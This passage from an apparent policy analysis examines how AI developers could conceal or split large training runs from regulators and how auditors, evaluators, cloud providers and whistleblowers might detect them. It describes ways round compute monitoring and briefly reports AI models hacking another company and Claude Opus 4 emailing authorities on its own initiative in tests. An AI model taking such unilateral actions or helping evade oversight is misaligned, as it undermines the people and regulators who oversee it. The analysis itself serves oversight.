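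American accounting rules require a company to include a vehicle like this in its own balance sheet if the company controls the activities that matter most to the vehicle's financial results and bears a significant share of its gains or losses. Meta concluded that it didn't control those activities, so it left the vehicle's assets and debts off its balance sheet. Its auditor, EY, listed this judgment among the most difficult matters in the 2025 audit. Meta's lease will appear on its balance sheet only when the lease begins.

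Despite its size, Hyperion hides relatively little about chips, because the venture pays for the buildings, power and cooling while Meta buys the chips itself. An arrangement for xAI hides more. In 2025 investors led by Valor Equity Partners organized an investment vehicle, with a target of about $20 billion, to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI. xAI decides what those chips compute but doesn't own them, so a count of only xAI's own equipment would miss them.

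None of this lowers a model's legal total, and there is no sign that anyone designed these vehicles to hide training. But the lenders are unlikely to notice a hidden run. They care about whether the tenant pays its rent and what the property would be worth if the tenant left, and neither depends much on which model the tenant is training.

### Would investors want to know?

Investors can profit when a company evades reporting and nobody finds out, but under present laws this conflict of interest is weak. Hiding a model saves about $1.5 million. Even if the chance of discovery were only 1%, hiding it would be a bad bet if discovery cost the company more than about $150 million. For a company worth $500 billion, that is a 0.03% fall in value. Sensible investors should therefore want such a company to file its reports.

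The conflict is much more serious if crossing a threshold brings a ban. In the earlier example, a prohibited model would earn $3 billion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the authorities catch the developer, which then loses $10 billion and earns nothing from the model. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $3 billion − 0.2 × $10 billion, or $400 million on average. An investor who expects to sell within a year may like the gamble even more, because whoever buys the shares will bear the loss if the authorities catch the developer later. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, however much harm the model does to other people.

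Some investors have an incentive to oppose a hidden run. A large index fund owns shares in several developers and their suppliers, so it could lose a lot if one company's violation led to an accident and a harsh response against the whole industry. Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they would gladly expose a hidden run. But they can't easily bet against a private company, and even a listed company's accounts would give them little evidence.

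### Why a financial auditor could approve the accounts

Financial auditors see more than investors do. They can examine invoices, contracts and lists of equipment, and ask managers to explain them. But they look for material errors in the accounts, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. As a rule of thumb, many auditors start with a threshold of 5% of pre-tax profit. Meta's pre-tax profit was about $86 billion in 2025, so the threshold would be about $4.3 billion, the cost of about 14 training runs at $300 million each.

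SEC staff warned in 1999 that even a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it conceals an unlawful transaction. But a hidden run may involve no misstatement in the accounts, because the company can record its spending on chips and electricity correctly. The violation would be a false figure in a notice to the European Commission or a missing transparency report in California, and a financial auditor doesn't ordinarily check either.

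The same limit applies to internal controls. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies the auditor must test them too. These controls should ensure that the company records a chip's cost properly, but they don't require it to record what the chip computed. In 2024 a federal judge rejected the SEC's argument, made under a related rule, that weak cybersecurity at SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, was a failure of "internal accounting controls". The judge held that the phrase refers to financial accounting. A court would probably find that it doesn't cover a company's compute logs either.

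A cover-up could still break accounting law. Listed companies must keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, whatever the amount, and knowingly falsifying them is illegal. If a manager relabelled a training invoice as customer service to mislead investigators, the company might break this rule even if it reported its total spending correctly.

The possible fine might also matter to an auditor. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $6 billion for Meta, based on its 2025 revenue. That is well above the rule-of-thumb figure. But American accounting rules generally don't require a company to disclose a possible claim that nobody has made, unless somebody will probably make it. A developer that expects its violation to stay secret can argue that no claim is probable. An auditor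 would have to look into the violation and tell the company's audit committee only if they came across it.

### What directors must oversee

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts can hold directors personally liable for failing to oversee legal compliance. The duty comes from a 1996 case called *Caremark*. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting violations to the board, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win these cases, because they must show bad faith and not just carelessness.

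*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows what can count as bad faith. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board had no food safety committee, didn't require managers to report on food safety and didn't regularly discuss it. The company pointed out that it had followed government food-safety rules and passed inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit go ahead anyway, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and the directors had made no effort to monitor it themselves.

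Compliance with AI safety law looks like a similar case for OpenAI or Anthropic. The comparison is less clear for Alphabet, which has many other businesses, and no court seems to have decided the question. A board could probably meet the duty without repeating the calculation itself, by asking for a regular report on which models are above a threshold and who checked the figures.

The duty therefore gives honest boards a reason to ask about hidden runs, but managers who intend to hide one have a strong reason not to tell them. Directors who approve a violation are in a worse legal position than directors who never hear of it, because knowingly breaking the law is disloyal under Delaware law even when it makes the company money. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Delaware court decisions don't bind it.

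OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual boards that should weaken pressure from investors. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has been able to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, and on safety questions the directors must not consider shareholders' profits. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can appoint a majority of the board.

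These arrangements affect directors' incentives more than their access to information. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said the board had learned of the release from Twitter. An internal training run would be even easier for directors to miss.

### Auditors who check safety

Six companies have now promised their boards more information. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January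 date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Those controls concern model alignment and whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments don't mention compute records. They also set no date for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

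From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits, and auditors will be able to demand the records they need, probably including compute totals. As in California, developers can probably redact trade secrets from what they publish.

In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organizations to test frontier models, starting by January 2028 (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). But an organization that tests the models a company gives it has no particular reason to look for models the company hasn't mentioned.

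**METR at Anthropic.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has the deepest access so far. Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. It compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. But it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish.

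METR conducted its first large study under such access between August and October 2026, to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It interviewed staff and examined internal data, including figures on training compute, and learned enough to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. METR also saw results for unreleased Anthropic models, which an outsider counting product launches would miss.

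The public learned much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers move faster. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says that no redaction was important to its conclusions, apart from those it noted.

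The most relevant part of the autumn study was METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known news site. An evaluator would need a similar breakdown to find a hidden run, but this check was not a search for undeclared training, and dropping it doesn't suggest that there was any.

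Erben and colleagues distinguish checking a declared compute total from checking that no run has gone undeclared. To look for an undeclared run, an evaluator could start with the total use of the company's chips and subtract what the company can explain. If a developer with 200,000 chips secretly used 30,000 of them for the 100-day run described above, 15% of its capacity would be unexplained, which is hard to miss. If the developer had a million chips, the same run would take up 3% and could pass for idle time or failed experiments. The evaluator would then need records of individual jobs and information about any chips the company rents elsewhere.

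In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four outside organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, so an engineer's word alone would not allow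 it to publicly disclose an undeclared training run.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can examine versions of the model saved during training and records of what the model did, but it seems to depend on OpenAI to say which run is the largest. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

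| Review | Are compute records in scope? | Who can limit publication? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Not in the published commitments | No published rule |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Probably, where an auditor needs them to judge compliance | Probably the developer, for trade secrets |
| California's SB 813 | Apparently not; it concerns model testing | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic | Partly; METR saw training-compute data, but Anthropic dropped the check of how it divides compute | Anthropic, through redactions |
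| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not among its stated questions | OpenAI, through redactions, delays and control over what employees' remarks Apollo can use |
| METR at OpenAI | Records of one run, not the company's total | OpenAI, through redactions and delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training data from inside models, not the company's total | OpenAI, through redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No; it reviews alignment tests | OpenAI, through redactions and delays |

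### How independent are the evaluators?

Safety evaluators also have conflicts of interest, though different ones from investors'. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. METR took no payment for its study at Anthropic, but it used free computing credits from the company. Anthropic also offered a job to one member of METR's team before or during the project. That person declined, and METR had a colleague review their work. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of credits for METR's inquiry into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

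*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR's staff have friends at AI companies and share a building with some of those companies' employees, and Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties could legally audit a client. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its government examiners, whereas METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions might cost it access to companies in future. It criticized them anyway, which is some evidence that it would not keep quiet about a hidden run. If Anthropic redacted the compute figures, METR could still disclose that a redaction had affected its conclusions, and regulators could then ask why.

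## Would cloud providers notice or report a split run?

A developer that rents its chips leaves billing records with its cloud provider. The provider would almost certainly notice a customer using enough chips to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, but it couldn't easily tell whether the customer had trained one large model, trained several small ones or used the chips to answer users' questions. If the customer divided the work among several providers, each would see only its own part. No provider appears to have a legal duty to report an American developer's training runs. Several of the largest developers also own their chips, so no outside provider sees their work.

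### What a provider can see

The idea of using cloud providers to check on AI developers comes largely from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compared providers to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and look into suspicious transactions. A provider could use its own records to check what a developer declares. It could also refuse to rent out chips for a large run until the developer proved it had notified the government.

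Heim and colleagues based their account of what providers know on interviews and published privacy policies.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it shows | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Electricity use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether machines are working on the same job | Partly, with some loss of efficiency |
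| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Roughly how much computing the customer did, and of what kind | Partly, with some loss of efficiency |
| Code, training data and model settings | No | What the customer trained | Yes, by encrypting it |

A provider can make a hardware-based estimate of a customer's compute from the first row alone, though it may have to guess the utilisation. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American threshold. Across the usual range of 20% to 60%, the total could be from about 5 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

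Even an exact figure would only be an upper limit on the size of any one model, because the customer may have used the same chips for experiments or for serving users. To narrow it down, the provider would have to identify what kind of job the chips were doing. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the internet. Researchers have built software that recognizes such patterns, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT. It reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model.

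Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a cloud provider would face, and a 5% error rate could lead a provider to report innocent customers to a regulator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

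### Several providers, one model

Splitting a run among one provider's data centres would hide little, because the provider has the records for all of them. Splitting it among several providers would hide more.

Heim and colleagues thought a well-placed threshold would make splitting a run across providers impractical. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Few providers are big enough. But this argument works only for a model far above the threshold. A developer training a model with 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP would need only two providers.

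The most detailed study of the problem is by Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. They rely on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support the training of a leading model.
- Providers record the chips, time, network traffic and similar details of each job.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
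- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, before its model is out of date.

They consider developers that divide the work into successive stages, share it among groups of chips running at the same time, or disguise it as something else. Their method flags any job that might be training, starting at about a hundredth of the legal threshold. It then adds up each customer's flagged jobs over time and across providers. Jobs that run at the same time count together if they exchange a lot of data. They argue that disguise doesn't defeat the method, because adding fake activity to a job doesn't remove the real computing.

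The time limit deals with developers that spread a run over a long period. Seferis and Fist would flag any customer computing fast enough to train a leading model in less than three or four years. For a model of 10^26 FLOP and a three-year limit, that means about 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 2,600 of the chips in the example. Plenty of companies probably rent that many just to run AI services, so Seferis and Fist seem optimistic in assuming that false alarms would be little burden because few customers are large enough to cause them.

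They conclude that detection is probably both feasible and practical. They base this on reasoning and didn't test the method on real cloud records or in a simulation. The assumption about sharing is also far from being met. Seferis and Fist say such sharing is only partly implemented, and Heim and colleagues warn that providers who exchanged details of their customers' work might face antitrust problems.

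Seferis and Fist say the method would fail if groups of chips could train parts of a model while exchanging almost no data. They think even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave a visible pattern. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, so groups that exchanged full updates only occasionally would still send about a terabyte each time, at regular intervals. Large customers also move terabytes for ordinary reasons, though perhaps less regularly. Seferis and Fist were also reassured by the small scale of the experiments they cited, which used four servers with eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since exceeded that scale, although it is still below the legal thresholds.

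### What cloud contracts allow

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines the published terms of the three largest cloud companies. Amazon and Google forbid customers from using their services for illegal activity, and Amazon reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. Amazon says it will disclose customers' content only to comply with the law or a binding government order. Microsoft likewise answers only requests made through a valid legal process, such as a subpoena. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process customers' data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

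A provider's ban on illegal use may not cover a hidden training run, because the violation is the failure to file a report or notice, not the training on the provider's machines. Amazon could argue that the training was part of an illegal scheme, but its terms allow but don't require it to investigate. Lu found no public evidence that the leading providers examine the details of the models their customers train. The biggest developers also probably negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly private.

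Customers can also prevent providers from looking at their data. All three companies let customers encrypt it, and offer "confidential computing", in which special hardware hides the data from the provider even while chips are processing it.

A law could require providers to report more than they do now. Lu thinks the US government could constitutionally demand objective measures, such as how much processing power a customer used or how long training lasted. American courts protect privacy less for business records shared with another company than for encrypted content. Forcing a provider to search encrypted training data would be much harder to defend. The provider might become an agent of the government, bound by the constitutional limits on searches, and an order to write decryption software might count as compelled speech.

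A count of chips and hours is therefore the easiest information to demand. Adding up the counts across providers could show that a developer's declared total was impossibly high, or that a large amount of computing was unexplained, but not that the unexplained computing went into a single model.

### Do American providers have to identify their customers?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any they knew were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included the customers' names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Providers would not have had to search for such training. According to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, the department received 522 comments, and some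 commenters warned that honest developers would move to providers outside the United States.

The proposal rested partly on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted, and the department does not seem to have finished it since. The rule would not have covered OpenAI renting chips from Microsoft anyway, because both are American. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required checks on American customers too, but none of the four current laws appears to do so.

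A newer federal rule does affect cloud providers. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that they know will provide significant computing power to customers headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop those customers from getting around chip export controls by renting chips in third countries.

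Unlike the 2024 reporting proposal for computing clusters, the rule guards against splitting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies above a chip performance threshold equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and regulators add up the performance of "linked data centers" that share work as one system. Operators will therefore need to know who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing each customer gets across sites. They could use the same records to check a domestic developer's training, but the rule doesn't require them to.

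Congress has considered another export control measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over rented chips. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In late July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress.

### Could the EU check a declared total?

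Cloud records would be most useful to the EU, because it requires a compute figure. The AI Office could compare a developer's two estimates and, as Erben and colleagues suggest, calculate a third from the energy used in training. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Smaller gaps are ambiguous, since honest estimates can differ twofold. If one method gave 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.8 × 10^25, both estimates could be honest, and the model could be on either side of the threshold.

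The developer supplies the figures for both estimates, so a dishonest one could adjust them until they agreed. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates cannot detect fraud, and that firmer proof would need either access to the hardware or records from a third party.

Cloud providers could supply those records, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary system in which developers ask their cloud providers to confirm their figures. This would help honest developers prove they had complied, but a dishonest one could decline or submit records from only some of its providers.

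The AI Office may already be able to get some of this evidence by asking a developer for its cloud invoices. A developer that left out some invoices would be deceiving the regulator a second time, and its cloud providers could contradict what it submitted.

The AI Office could also look for undeclared runs. It could map large clusters from public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips, or from chip sales if sellers had to disclose them. It could estimate a model's compute from its test scores, though better algorithms and training data would distort the estimate. Satellite images and energy monitoring could reveal secret data centres, but Erben and colleagues would reserve these intrusive methods for firms suspected of persistent fraud.

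### When the developer owns the chips

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI control large clusters of their own. If billing records exist for their internal work, another department of the same company keeps them. Ansari lists this as a main limitation of cloud records, along with each provider's records covering only that provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that supplies itself, so that it couldn't escape them by calling the work internal. That would create records for a regulator to inspect, but the people keeping them would work for the company under inspection.

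OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies with a stake in their success. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google are in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships, because the cloud provider and the developer both profit when the developer advances quickly. They recommend outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps legal limits on the partnerships themselves.

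Active collusion seems unlikely under present laws. Hiding a model saves its developer about $1.5 million, and a provider the size of Microsoft would be foolish to falsify records for a share of that. But a provider can help by not asking questions, which is free and currently legal. It also has a lot of revenue to protect, since the 30,000 chips in the example would bring in $144 million over 100 days at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. If the law banned such runs, a provider that reported one would lose that revenue and damage its own investment.

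OpenAI and Anthropic also use several providers each, for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI has rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, and Anthropic from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No single provider can calculate either company's total compute use.

One way around the problem is for chips to count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they would be the weakest option against a company determined to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they would be widespread in the early 2030s at the earliest.

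### Does it help that so few companies own enough chips?

Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think distributed training has changed little so far. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they estimate that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases and have cloud providers share information about their largest customers. Anyone building a secret network of smaller sites would still need scarce chips and large fibre-optic projects, which are hard to hide.

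This optimism comes from a small group of researchers. Heim also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud* and the EU study by Erben and colleagues, and Tim Fist co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud* and the study of detection methods. Their agreement therefore isn't independent confirmation, though they may still be right.

Reinforcement learning, however, requires chips to exchange updates less often than pre-training does, so developers can spread it over distant sites more easily and with fewer new cables. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that this kind of training was still poorly understood. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to recognize, because much of the computing is the model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

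The small number of chip owners helps most against a company that nobody is watching, because that company would have to get its chips from one of them. It helps less with large developers such as Google and OpenAI. Regulators already know these companies have enough chips to pass 10^26 FLOP many times over, and counting the chips would not show which models the companies had trained.

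## How many employees would know, and what protects them if they report it?

Hundreds of employees would know that a large training run had taken place, but perhaps only 5 to 20 would know both its total compute and what the company had told a regulator. The chance that one of them would expose a false figure within two years could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 30%, depending on how readily people leak secrets. California, New York and Illinois protect employees who report a violation of the state's AI law, even if nobody is in danger. An employee in California who reports a false compute figure to the EU has the weakest protection, even though only the EU requires companies to report a figure.

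### Who would know?

Some developers list the people who worked on a model. OpenAI credited roughly 280 people for GPT-4, DeepSeek about 200 for V3, Meta more than 500 for Llama 3, and Google more than 3,000 for Gemini 2.5. These lists are not strictly comparable, since Meta, for example, included only people who had worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project. The lists also tend to leave out people who would know about a training run without building the model, such as accountants and data-centre technicians.

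Far fewer people work on the part of training that uses the most compute. OpenAI named fewer than 20 core contributors to GPT-4's pre-training, including the leads for the supercomputer, the data and the model's architecture. Many of the other contributors worked on image input, reinforcement learning, testing or deployment. DeepSeek listed fewer than 20 of its 200 contributors under "business and compliance", the group most likely to deal with regulators.

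The first row of the next table comes from these lists. The other rows are guesses.

| What the person knows | Who is likely to know it | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| That the run took place | Researchers, engineers, data-centre and finance staff | 200 to 3,000 |
| Its total compute | Pre-training leads, cluster managers, senior executives | 30 to 100 |
| What the company reported | Lawyers, policy staff, senior executives | 10 to 30 |
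| Both the total and the report | A few executives, technical leads and lawyers | 5 to 20 |

Anyone who can look up a model's parameter count and number of training tokens can estimate its total training compute, so the number of employees who could do this depends on how tightly the company restricts its records.

More people could notice a model that the company had not declared at all. An engineer who knew that a model had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP could see that it was missing from the EU's published list of models with systemic risk. In California, a missing transparency report would be just as visible once the company released the model. But managers could say that the company's lawyers had found a lawful reason to leave the model out, such as the EU's exclusion for distillation, and few engineers could check that claim.

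### Splitting adds witnesses, but automation may remove them

Rahman argues that splitting a run makes it harder to keep secret, because somebody has to install and maintain the machines at every site. A 10^26 FLOP run split across small unregistered sites would need about 4,700 sites with 16 chips each. If one technician could look after 20 sites, the developer would need about 235 technicians. None of them would know the model's total compute, but they might well wonder why their employer was spreading expensive chips across thousands of small buildings. Rahman accepts that a small team could in principle do the same training inside one secure facility.

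This matters less for the largest developers. Splitting a run among a few of their own data centres adds hardly any witnesses, because those sites already have staff.

AI agents could reduce the number of employees who would know about evasion. They can write training code, monitor a run overnight and draft a regulatory filing, so fewer people may need to handle the compute figures. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. Some people would probably still have to know, since executives approve the budget for a large run and a company representative is responsible for the filing.

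Agents also leave written logs, and a few have reported apparent wrongdoing themselves. In 2025 tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities or the press about serious fraud if testers gave it the necessary tools and told it to take initiative. A developer planning to deceive a regulator would presumably not give its agents such tools.

### A formula for keeping secrets

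In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) proposed a formula for the chance that a group fails to keep a secret. He designed it to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings.

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of exposures per year, so the chance of exposure within t years is:

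L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

This version assumes that the number of people stays constant. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) changed the formula only for groups that grow or shrink.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (30,000 people for 6 years), the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people for 25 years), and flawed forensic work at the FBI (500 people for 6 years). Grimes assumed each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave a leak rate of about 4 in a million per person per year for the first two, and about 245 in a million for the FBI case.

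The technology industry seems to leak more. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and SemiAnalysis published its supposed specifications the following July. If the 280 people on OpenAI's list knew them, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 0.4%. The same method gives about 0.5% for Greyball, the software Uber used to deceive city inspectors, if about 50 people kept it secret for three years.

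| Leak rate per person per year | Basis | Chance of exposure in two years: 20 people | Chance of exposure in two years: 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% | PRISM | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.025% | FBI forensics | 1% | 9% |
| 0.4% | GPT-4's specifications | 14% | 67% |
| 1% | Assumption | 31% | 82% |

For the same 200 people over the same two years, the estimated chance of exposure ranges from about 0.2% to 82%, depending on the assumed leak rate. The 82% is partly a result of Grimes's formula, which never allows more than one expected exposure per year and so can't give more than about 86% for two years. If each of the 200 people independently had a 1% chance of talking each year, the chance that at least one would talk within two years would be 98%.

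Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, thinks the method is seriously flawed. All three of Grimes's examples are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the estimated leak rates may be too high, as Grimes acknowledges. But Grimes also counted everyone who worked at an institution as knowing its secret, which makes the rates too low. If only 300 of the National Security Agency's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the leak rate would be 100 times higher, at about 0.04%. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

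Hagen also questions the assumption that any leak exposes a secret. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals for years before it became a scandal. Readers might similarly dismiss an anonymous post about a model's true size as another rumour, although the EU's AI Office could investigate it by demanding the developer's records.

Hagen also considers the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three secrets had not helped to plan them. Edward Snowden and the FBI's Frederic Whitehurst discovered what their colleagues were doing. Hagen replies that they were still insiders. The whistleblower at an AI company might likewise be an engineer who came across an unexplained training job, so counting only the people who planned the deception could understate the risk of exposure.

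The PRISM rate is probably too low for an AI company, because Snowden faced decades in prison, whereas an AI engineer would mainly risk a job and some shares. The GPT-4 rate may be too high, because passing on technical gossip is easier than accusing an employer of breaking the law. A rate between the FBI's and 1% seems reasonable. For the 20 people who might know both figures, that gives a chance of exposure between 1% and 31%. An executive who expected to lose billions of dollars if caught would have to take even a 1% chance seriously.

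### Who exposes corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. When they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%.

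Dyck and colleagues think access to information explains much of this. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their ordinary work, while an investor or a lawyer has to go looking for it. Employees might matter even more for exposing a hidden training run, because the company's accounts would show so little of it. But the study covers only frauds that came out, so it can't show how many stayed hidden.

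Money also made a large difference. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare employees are more likely to qualify because the government pays for a large share of American healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical companies were. They found no sign that rewards encouraged weak cases, since a smaller share of suits ended in dismissal or a small settlement in healthcare than in other industries.

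The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new legal protection against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more frauds as a result. Of the whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

### Which laws cover a false compute report?

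Whistleblower laws typically protect people who report lawbreaking, a danger to the public, or both. A false compute report may put nobody in immediate danger, so an employee would usually have to rely on the protection for reporting lawbreaking.

SB 53 created special protection for "covered employees". FindLaw's copy of the California code defines them as employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The protection covers reports of a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or of a violation of the act. San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts had also protected contractors, board members and all other employees, and that legislators narrowed the definition in the first week of September 2025. A co-sponsor of the bill told the newspaper that AI companies were worried about their trade secrets.

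The narrow definition matters less for reports of a hidden training run than for warnings about a dangerous model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, including a violation of SB 53. An engineer could therefore report that the company had released a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP without the required transparency report. But an engineer who knew only that the company had misstated a model's compute might have no violation to report, because California doesn't require companies to disclose a compute figure.

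SB 53's special protections apply only to frontier developers. If a company has never admitted to training a model above 10^26 FLOP, a fired employee might first have to prove that it did. The general law applies to all employers, but it has an exception for trade secrets, according to the copy on LegalFina. A company could argue that its compute total is a trade secret. A 2016 federal law shields people from liability under trade secret law when they confidentially report a suspected legal violation to the government, but it doesn't stop an employer from firing them.

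LawAI identifies several other gaps:

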